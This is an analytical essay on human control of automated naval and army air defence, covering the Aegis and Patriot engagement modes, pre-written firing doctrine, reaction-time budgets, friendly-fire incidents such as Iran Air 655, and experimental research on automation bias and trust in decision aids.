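Aegis has four settings, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, sailors choose the track, prepare the shot and fire it themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still needs a person to act before the missile launches. In Auto-Special, the system fires without further approval at any track that meets conditions the crew has entered.

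Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that is a warship's last defence against missiles. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts reports that Phalanx can track up to six targets at once. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages missiles without immediate human supervision.

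| Setting | What a person must do | If nobody acts | How a person stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis manual | Choose the track, prepare the shot and fire | Nothing launches | Withhold the order, or abort the missile in flight |
| Aegis Semi-Auto | Finish the preparation and fire | Nothing launches | As above |
| Aegis Auto SM | Approve the shot | Nothing launches | As above |
| Aegis Auto-Special | Nothing, once the mode and the firing key are on | A missile launches | Turn the key off, or abort the missile in flight |
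| Patriot semi-automatic | Authorise the engagement | Nothing launches | Withhold approval, or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot automatic | Nothing, once the launchers are ready | A missile launches | Halt the engagement, put the launchers on standby, or abort the missile in flight |
| Phalanx automatic | Nothing | The gun fires | Order it to hold fire, or leave automatic mode |

A Phalanx operator has to act before the gun fires because nobody can recall a shell. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the US frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when it fired at decoy chaff launched by the battleship *Missouri*, and a few rounds hit the battleship.

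Turning off the firing key on an Aegis ship, called the Fire Inhibit Switch, disables the weapons at the hardware level. Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, the tactical action officer turned the key on just before a shot and off again straight afterwards. Because Auto-Special cannot fire with the key off, one cannot tell from the mode's name alone whether a ship will shoot on its own. But the demonstration used one simulated track at a time, and everyone knew it was a target. During hours of drone and missile attacks, a crew might have to leave the key on and would then lose this extra check.

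Captain Galluch, the officer who ran the demonstration, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two threats. But a watch of ten or twelve people may miss something if cruise missiles arrive from several directions while it is also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats. He had been comfortable sailing in the Persian Gulf for months with no automatic rules active, as long as the crew had tested them and had them ready.

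### Rules written before the fight

The conditions for automatic action on an Aegis ship are in doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that the crew enters at a console. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, lists the kinds of condition they can use:

- where the track is, including its range, bearing and altitude
- how it is moving, including its course, speed and closest point of approach
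- its identity label and its response to IFF queries
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

A hypothetical statement might cover any air track that is within 25 kilometres on a bearing from 020 to 110 degrees, is flying below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second, will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship, and gives no IFF reply. The action might be to fire two missiles in Auto-Special. The statement takes effect only when someone activates it.

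The jet that *Gettysburg* shot down was flying at about 154 metres a second and 610 metres up. It would have met neither the speed nor the height condition, so the system would not have fired on it under this statement. But a drone flying at 50 metres a second would not meet the speed condition either. If the crew lowers the threshold to 40 metres a second to catch drones, the statement also covers a friendly helicopter flying low towards the ship with a broken transponder. The IFF condition gives no protection if the ship's own IFF equipment is faulty, as it was on *Gettysburg*.

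Choosing that threshold is a decision about force, because it settles, before anyone has seen the aircraft, which ones the ship will shoot at and who bears the risk of a mistake. Scharre describes doctrine as a way for captains to delegate their decisions in advance, and Galluch said the aim is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". A well-written doctrine statement does reflect a conscious decision, but that decision concerns a class of tracks its writers imagined, and nobody has decided that a particular track, with whatever is odd about it, belongs in that class.

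Deciding in advance also leaves time to debate thresholds, which a crew doesn't have when a missile is on its way. A board of officers and senior sailors starts writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. The board groups the statements into packages, some for ordinary conditions and some for attacks that could overwhelm the crew, and one button can activate a whole package. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless written orders delegate that power to the tactical action officer.

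Scharre argues that good doctrine could also have prevented the *Vincennes* shootdown, because Iran Air 655 was on a commercial route and answering IFF queries. This holds only if the doctrine statement relies on the route and the IFF reply rather than the identity label, which the crew got wrong. Even then, the statement would not help if the crew could ignore it and fire manually.

When a ship arrives in a region, the crew turns the firing key off and runs the statements to see whether ordinary traffic would trigger them. Suppose 1,000 independent tracks pass without a false trigger. By the 3/n rule, the crew can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such tracks would cause one. But the test does not show what the statements would do during an attack, when friendly jets leave their usual routes and equipment fails.

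Statements also interact, because a track may meet the conditions of several at once. Twenty statements form 190 pairs. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed did not trust Aegis to fire on its own, partly because they did not understand how the statements combine. The Ship Self-Defense System on American carriers and amphibious ships raises similar problems. It either recommends an engagement or, in automatic mode, starts firing weapons and launching decoys. DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2022 that the Navy was developing a version with major changes to its engagement doctrine and weapon scheduling. A crew that had tested its rules on the old software would have good reason to test them again on the new version.

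### How many seconds people get

The case for automatic modes rests mainly on time. A rough budget for one sea-skimming missile needs these assumptions:

- The radar first sees the missile at about 27.6 kilometres, the horizon worked out earlier for an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5.
- The missile flies straight at the ship at a constant speed v, in metres a second.
- The ship has to intercept it at least 5 kilometres away.
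- The interceptor averages 900 metres a second, so it needs 5.6 seconds to get there.
- The equipment needs 8 seconds to confirm the track, calculate the shot and launch.

The time left for people, in seconds, is then

(27,600 − 5,000)/v − 5,000/900 − 8

| Missile speed | Time left for people |
|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 62 seconds |
| 850 m/s | 13 seconds |
| 1,020 m/s | 9 seconds |

In Montgomery's fictional attack on an American destroyer, a Chinese YJ-12 missile flies at about three times the speed of sound. According to the chapter on the *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* in a US Navy training manual, the whole sequence from first detection to engagement takes less than a minute.

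With 62 seconds, a watch team can repeat the IFF query, look at the flight schedule and ask the electronic warfare operator whether the track is emitting like a missile. It might also ask another ship what its sensors show. A radio warning takes perhaps 15 seconds to speak and needs at least as long for a reply, so the team would have to do some of these steps at the same time. With 13 seconds, an officer can read the speed, height and label on the display and perhaps ask one question, which in practice means approving the system's label without checking it.

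Better evidence partly offsets the shortage of time. Many friendly aircraft fly at up to 300 metres a second, so a track at that speed could be a returning friendly jet. Nothing friendly is likely to approach a ship at 850 metres a second, 5 metres above the sea, so a track moving that way is strong evidence of a missile if it is real and the measurements are right. The remaining danger is a false track, since interference or a software fault can produce a contact with any speed, and 13 seconds is very little time to detect the error.

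Late detection leaves people much less time. If the radar first picks up the missile at 20 kilometres, they have 36 seconds against the slow missile and 4 seconds against the fast one.

Automatic firing also has limited benefit against the fast missile. With no human delay, the ship can intercept the 850-metre-a-second missile at about 10.7 kilometres instead of 5, but it still cannot fire, spend five seconds checking the result and fire again before the missile is within 5 kilometres. Against the slow missile, the ship could do all this and still leave people about 48 seconds before the first shot. So a navy could keep a person in the loop for subsonic missiles and reserve Auto-Special for supersonic ones. Aegis allows this, because each doctrine statement can use a different mode.

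If six slow missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has about 10 seconds per missile instead of the 62 available for a single one.

### Why one number cannot describe a system

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of such arrangements in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1, a person does everything. At level 2, the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7, it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8, it does so only on request, and at level 9 only when its program calls for it. At level 10, it acts without any human involvement.

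Auto SM and Patriot's semi-automatic mode fit level 5 fairly well. Auto-Special and Patriot's automatic mode are close to level 6, but if the veto period lasts only a second or two, they are level 7 in practice.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table gives rough ratings for two imaginary air defence units. In the first, the computer labels the tracks and recommends shots, and a person approves each launch. In the second, people label every track, and the computer fires at whatever they have marked hostile.

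| Function | Computer labels, person fires | People label, computer fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7 | 7 |
| Analysing it | 7 | 3 |
| Choosing an action | 4 | 6 |
| Carrying it out | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 5.75 | 5.75 |

The two units have the same average but fail in different ways. In the first, a bad classification rule can put a hostile symbol on an airliner, and the person who approves the launch may have no other evidence. In the second, a tired operator's wrong label can lead straight to a launch. Rating only the last function would also be misleading, because the first unit would look safer for having a person fire the weapon, even though people in the second unit examine the identity of every track.

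This matters for air defence because automation has spread furthest through the earlier functions. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) describe an overall change in the operator's role from active control to passive supervision.

### The Tornado

The Patriot batteries' job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

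The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. It had just started its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer and launched a missile, killing both airmen instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists a series of contributing factors:

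- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about, probably a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted Mode 4 before the flight and found it working.
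- Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The planners who set the aircraft's return route had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

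The crew had about a minute to decide, close to the 62 seconds in the budget above. That was enough time to check the computer's classification, but the battery had almost no other information to check it against. The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

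On the ten-level scale, this launch was at level 5, since people made the final decision. The computer had already identified the target, using criteria that other people had written years before. An Aegis crew could have narrowed such criteria to fit the local threat. According to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew that fired had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, which would mean that the procedures permitted the mistake.

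### The Hornet

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Meanwhile, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The strike destroyed the radar but hurt nobody, Montgomery writes.

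On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. One battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, and another battery reported one seconds later. The reports made everyone more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises Central Command's findings. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the Hornets.

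Hawley gives a different account of that order. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The two accounts may describe the same instruction, since it had the effect of an order to launch even though the director did not intend one.

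The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. According to Central Command's summary, as the Post reports it, the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and when the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, it found no missile and homed in on the nearby Hornet. Hawley's version explains more, because the summary gives no reason why a jet should look like a much faster missile. If Hawley is right and the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report was poor confirmation.

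The standby arrangement was meant to add human control, but it made control harder to understand. Making a launcher ready is a preparation in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it is the decision to fire if a track is already classified as a missile. A separate button for approving the launch would have been safer than a step whose effect depended on a setting at another site.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and the Post reports that Central Command took no disciplinary action.

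### What the inquiries concluded

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Second, the big air defence systems, including Patriot and Aegis, did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and operators were trained to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not this war.

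By the board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. The two wrongful shootdowns were only one for every 20,500 sorties. However, Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that they were two of just 11 American engagements, or 18%. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the batteries had made the same two errors, the share would have been about 1%. The same software and mode can therefore be reasonable in a war with many enemy missiles but reckless in one with few.

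The board recommended repairing the IFF system, adding safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control over each engagement. An Army briefing in 2003 had already gone further, advising crews to operate Patriot manually and to avoid leaving batteries to fight on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and hesitating in a nuclear war would be disastrous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning jets. Its automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

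When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic control. The apparent success against Iraqi Scuds then made the Army overconfident. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training did not cover this. Hawley calls the underlying mistake "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators without asking what those tasks are or whether people can do them. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the mode selected.

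Hawley has a stake in this account, since he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board separately reached similar conclusions about trust and operator control. Hawley also doesn't oppose automatic modes in principle, and thinks people who supervise too closely could lose a battle against a large missile attack.

After the Hornet's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. Getting approval often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop. The Army later improved training and added oversight of engagement decisions, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

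Scharre contrasts the Navy's Aegis crews, who write and test their own rules, with the Army's Patriot crews, who in 2003 relied on rules that engineers had written long before. Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of a destroyer, while the officer who made the decision in the Tornado case was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

### Modes in recent fighting

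Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another accident like the *Vincennes* shootdown. The *Gettysburg* shootdown in 2024 weakens the case that the Navy's culture is enough to prevent such accidents, since it involved an experienced captain and a human decision to fire. TWZ's account of the investigation does not give the cruiser's engagement mode, but its emphasis on the human decision suggests that Auto-Special did not fire the missiles.

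More than 30 American surface warships have taken part in the Red Sea fighting, but little is public about which engagement modes they used. The loss of three F-15s to friendly fire over Kuwait adds little evidence, because the public account leaves unclear even whose IFF equipment failed.

The clearest evidence of automatic fire in the Red Sea probably comes from the destroyer *Gravely*. In January 2024 it used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to US officials. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers that distance in a little over five seconds. This timing suggests that the gun may well have been in automatic mode, but does not confirm it. Watts warns that open sources generally cannot confirm what the operator did, even when they show what the weapon can do by itself.

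## How operators use and misuse machine advice

In every engagement mode that leaves the decision to fire to a person, the crew can refuse the machine's advice. Whether they refuse at the right moment depends on when people trust a machine and when they stop. Psychologists have studied this in many experiments. Most participants were students with an hour or two of training, so the exact error rates would not carry over to an experienced watch team. The patterns are more useful because several recur across quite different tasks.

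### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. This happens partly through laziness, but also because checking takes time and attention and rarely finds an error when the aid is nearly always right. An operator who has confirmed fifty correct labels in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. A more reliable aid makes fewer errors, but the operator is therefore less likely to catch each one.

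*Automated decision aids* (2023) found that participants using an aid in a simulated air traffic control task were more accurate than people working alone when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer. Participants mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but they used a reliable aid's advice directly in the decision, as if it were evidence.

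*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment closer to the work of an operations room, in which 126 people looked for a hostile ship on a simplified radar display. One of six ships was either closing in on the participant's ship or copying its movements, while the others followed their own courses. About a quarter of all moves were random. Participants steered their own ship for 5 to 35 moves to see which of the others responded, and from the sixth move software highlighted the most suspicious ship.

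The software was right 87% of the time. Participants using it found the right answer 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for people without it in earlier versions of the task. They would probably have done better by copying it every time. When the software highlighted the wrong ship, participants still chose that ship 71% of the time, and they rejected about one in ten correct highlights. Some of the agreement with wrong advice may not have been automation bias, because the software and the participant watched the same moves, and an unlucky sequence could mislead both.

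*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found that participants sought help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it, although unreliable advice could then worsen their performance. On a ship, the tracks that puzzle the crew often have little or contradictory evidence, which makes them hard for a classifier too.

Knowing a little about AI may increase automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for sailors, a short familiarisation course could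 make some of them trust a new system too much.

A related experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants have 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belongs to their own side or the enemy. The time pressure is realistic, but the answer depends on three features of the aircraft's shape. A watch team could also use the track's behaviour and IFF replies, and consult colleagues.

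### Distrust after false alarms

The opposite mistake is to ignore correct advice. An operator who has investigated a string of false alarms learns to distrust alarms and may respond slowly to the next one or silence it. This is reasonable if the alarms are worthless, but people tend to judge an aid by its last few results rather than its whole record.

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 240 students who had classified vessels on a maritime display with advice from an automated aid. After each vessel, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's true reliability changed without warning, in one condition from 90% to 30% and back. The students' estimates moved in the right direction but lagged behind, and the latest result had a large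 effect on them.

The model that fitted best has two running estimates, a slow one and a fast one. After each result, each estimate r changes to

r + α × (result − r)

where the result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. People go by the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than some threshold, in which case they switch to the fast one.

In one condition, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. Suppose an operator with these values thinks the aid is 90% reliable. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 59%. The gap is just under the threshold, so the operator hardly changes their mind. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and the operator's opinion of the aid falls to 38%. An aid that really is 90% reliable will make two errors in a row about once in every hundred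 pairs of independent decisions, so operators on a busy watch would see this fairly often.

Individuals varied a lot. In one condition, where the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70% before recovering, a model with no learning was the best fit for nearly half of the students the researchers could classify. A watch team may therefore include one person who gives up on the aid after two mistakes and another who never revises an opinion formed in training.

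### Losing the picture and the skill

People remember what they work out for themselves better than what they are shown. An operator who plots, compares and labels tracks builds a mental picture of the area. If software does that work, the operator may look at every track and still have little idea what each has been doing. This loss of situation awareness does no harm until the software fails, when the operator has to rebuild the picture in seconds.

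Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, tested how much this depends on what the software takes over. Students tracked the position and behaviour of contacts around a simulated submarine without automation, with a low degree of automation that gathered and analysed information, or with a high degree that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the software either stopped working or began giving wrong advice.

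The low degree of automation improved performance moderately but reduced situation awareness. The high degree improved performance more and lowered workload, without reducing awareness further. Students in both groups did worse than the unaided group on a separate task that the software did not support. But they managed to return to manual work when they knew the automation was off, and those with the high degree also coped when its advice became wrong. This is evidence against the common assumption that recommending decisions is always more harmful than sorting information. However, the experiment lasted only hours, so its results may not hold over a deployment of several months.

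Skills fade over time without practice, and a junior officer who has always had machine advice may never acquire them. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), maritime personnel raised over-reliance among junior watch officers as a central concern, because it could weaken their vigilance, judgement of traffic and long-term skills.

The experiment by Patton and colleagues suggests that people can quickly come to depend on an aid. After 16 rounds with the aid, participants did two without it and performed worse than they had at the start, despite having practised for most of 45 minutes. Two rounds per person is limited evidence. Participants had probably stopped keeping track of the ships themselves and did not readily start again. Loss of skill is a less likely explanation, because they had only just begun to learn the task.

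### Iran Air 655

The best-known case of a crew misreading its combat system is the shootdown of Iran Air flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Airbus A300 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the data that Aegis had recorded on tape. The two differed on most of the details that had made the airliner look like an attacker.

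That morning, *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner took off for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Its airport, Bandar Abbas, was also a military airfield, and the cruiser's crew had been warned that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there. The flight's normal route passed close to the cruiser. A petty officer looked for the flight in the airline timetable but missed it. The room was dark, the lights flickered whenever the guns fired, and time zone differences probably added to the confusion.

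The same petty officer then reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. To query an aircraft, the operator placed a gate over its position, and the equipment accepted replies only from within that small area. The gate did not follow the aircraft. It apparently stayed over Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew away, and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Someone called out that the track was an F-14, and much of the team treated it as one from then on.

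Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. He had intended to fire at 20 miles but held off while the crew sent more warnings. They sent most of these on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive. The warnings on the civil frequency addressed an unidentified aircraft by its speed and position, and the pilots may not have realised they were being called. Meanwhile, an operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up.

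| Shortly before launch | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | A civil code only | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Height | About 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and fixation on the task had probably distorted the crew's reports, which the report called "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". On this account, Aegis had the right data but the crew believed something else, so the error was not automation bias. A crew that had trusted the recorded height and speed more would have been less likely to fire.

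But the display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and heading, but not its altitude. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude as a number on a small screen, remember it and compare it with the next reading. The Navy's own review recommended a better display of altitude.

Some later analysts have suggested a different cause for the reports of a descent. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate *Sides* was also tracking it, as 4131, and the data link kept that number when it merged the two tracks. The system then apparently reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. This would explain the reports without anyone having distorted the data, but it does not account for the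 false IFF report.

Gene Rochlin, who studies the organisation of complex technical systems, argued that the inquiry drew too sharp a line between sound equipment and faulty people, because the crew could work only with what the equipment showed them. David Carlson, the captain of *Sides*, instead criticised the cruiser's conduct. He had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat, and he later wrote that *Vincennes* had a reputation for aggressiveness.

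In 1992, *Newsweek* reported that *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters during the fight, a fact that the published version of the inquiry did not disclose. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, acknowledged the ship's position but denied a cover-up. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

A modern classifier that used height, speed and course might well have labelled the flight correctly, which is a fair argument for such software. But the crew already had the correct height and speed and did not use them. A correct label would have helped only if someone had noticed it and believed it over the reports of an F-14.

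### What a second check is worth

The crew of *Sides* judged the airliner correctly partly because they had their own radar and had not spent the previous minutes hearing that the aircraft was an F-14. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such independence can help.

Suppose a machine misidentifies 2% of tracks on each of two ships. On the first, the checker has independent evidence, such as a camera or another ship's radar, and misses a fifth of those errors. On the second, the checker sees only the machine's own display and misses nine tenths.

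| | Errors left in 1,000 tracks | Share of tracks |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 20 | 2% |
| Checker with independent evidence | 4 | 0.4% |
| Checker with the same display | 18 | 1.8% |

A person confirms every label on both ships, but one ship has more than four times as many errors as the other. Adding a second, independent checker who also misses a fifth of them would cut the errors from 4 to 0.8 per 1,000. A second person at the same display would catch very few, since whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second. Separate instruments are not always independent either. According to one retired captain, several kinds of evidence on *Gettysburg* all passed through the same faulty program.

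The table does not include the errors checkers add by overruling correct labels. If the independent checker wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct labels, this adds about 10 errors, for a total of 14. At 2%, the total is about 24, which is worse than having no checker. These added errors matter more when the machine is more accurate. If the machine makes only 2 errors in 1,000, a checker who wrongly changes 1% of correct labels adds about 10 errors and can remove at most 2.

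If there is time, a crew can avoid much of this loss by looking again when the checker and the machine disagree, instead of letting the checker's answer replace the machine's. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) reaches the stricter conclusion, from experiments on decision aids, that people and aids should form a team only when their abilities complement each other.

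### Explanations and confidence labels

Designers often propose that a machine should show its reasons so that people can spot bad ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students, who each chose 200 times between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle each time and was right 75% of the time.

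For half of the missions, the aid also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had considered. If it had overlooked the rain, for instance, its chart had no rain symbol, and a student could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

Among students who saw no confidence labels, the explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, from 72% to 73%. This amounts to a drop from about 18 mistakes per 100 missions to between 13 and 14, almost entirely because students overruled correct advice less often. They also decided about a second faster. These benefits are real, but they do little for a captain who mainly worries about the aid's rare errors. The charts contained the information students needed to catch those errors, but seem mostly to have reassured them.

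About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, labels they knew meant 60% and 90%. When the aid was highly confident, these students accepted more of its correct advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of its wrong advice (64% against 74%). The two effects cancelled out, so the labels brought no overall gain.

The labels in the experiment were also accurate, which a navy can't take for granted. If a classifier misidentifies a new type of missile with high confidence, the label will make the crew less careful with the track that most needs checking.

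Pilots have gained more from such information. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

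*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that letting students choose when to see a fuller display, with explanations, did not improve their decisions in two experiments with 73 and 88 participants. People might be less likely to ignore explanations they have asked for, but the students asked for the fuller display on only 39% and 43% of missions, although it took no extra time. In the first experiment, they did not ask significantly more often on missions with a larger financial penalty for mistakes.

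The same paper pools six experiments that used this task. On average, fuller explanations made people faster, more trusting, more likely to accept correct advice and more inclined to agree with the aid in general. They did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. The ship-hunting experiment found no benefit from adding a sentence of reasons, such as a count of the recent moves a ship had copied, and participants who saw one trusted the aid more but were no more accurate.

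Telling people when an aid tends to fail may work better than explaining each answer. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested 98 students on a simulated submarine periscope with a ship-recognition aid that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Informative communication helped the students match their trust to the aid's reliability, while superficial human-like features did not. Fog is an easy case because anyone can see it and learn to distrust the aid in it, but an operator gets no such warning when the classifier is processing an unfamiliar missile.

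### Changing the display, the task and the training

Research supports showing operators the underlying evidence more strongly than it supports explaining a conclusion to them. In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, some participants in the ship-hunting task saw a line through each ship's last nine positions. This improved their detection of hostile ships, although they still fell well short of the best possible performance. The line let them see where a ship had been instead of having to remember it. A similar line for altitude on *Vincennes* would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily.

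After the shootdown, the US Navy funded TADMUS, a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. One of its experimental displays listed the evidence for and against each possible identity of a track. At a 2023 panel, Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation, suggested that systems that recommend actions could similarly show the pros and cons of several options instead of only the highest-scoring one. He said this would encourage users to be more critical (summarised in Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*).

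Van Diggelen also warned that operators have no time to consider long explanations. He would let the machine calculate safety or mission effectiveness but leave the trade-off between them to a person. These are an expert's recommendations, not experimental results. Leaving the trade-off to a person is hard in weapon assignment, which depends on values that people set in advance.

Another remedy is to ask for the operator's own answer before revealing the machine's. The students whose data Strickland and colleagues analysed worked in this order, as did those in the aircraft-identification surveys. This makes the operator look at the evidence and leaves a record of every disagreement, but it does not ensure that people combine the two answers well. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* describes three experiments in which people searched X-ray images of baggage for knives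 with an aid that was 93% reliable. The researchers varied, among other things, when the advice appeared relative to the image, but performance still came closest to the least efficient strategy they considered.

Having operators enter their own label before they see the machine's also takes time. The practice suits a watch that is sorting merchant ships and airliners over several hours, but an operator with 13 seconds to decide about a fast missile may use up most of that time entering a label.

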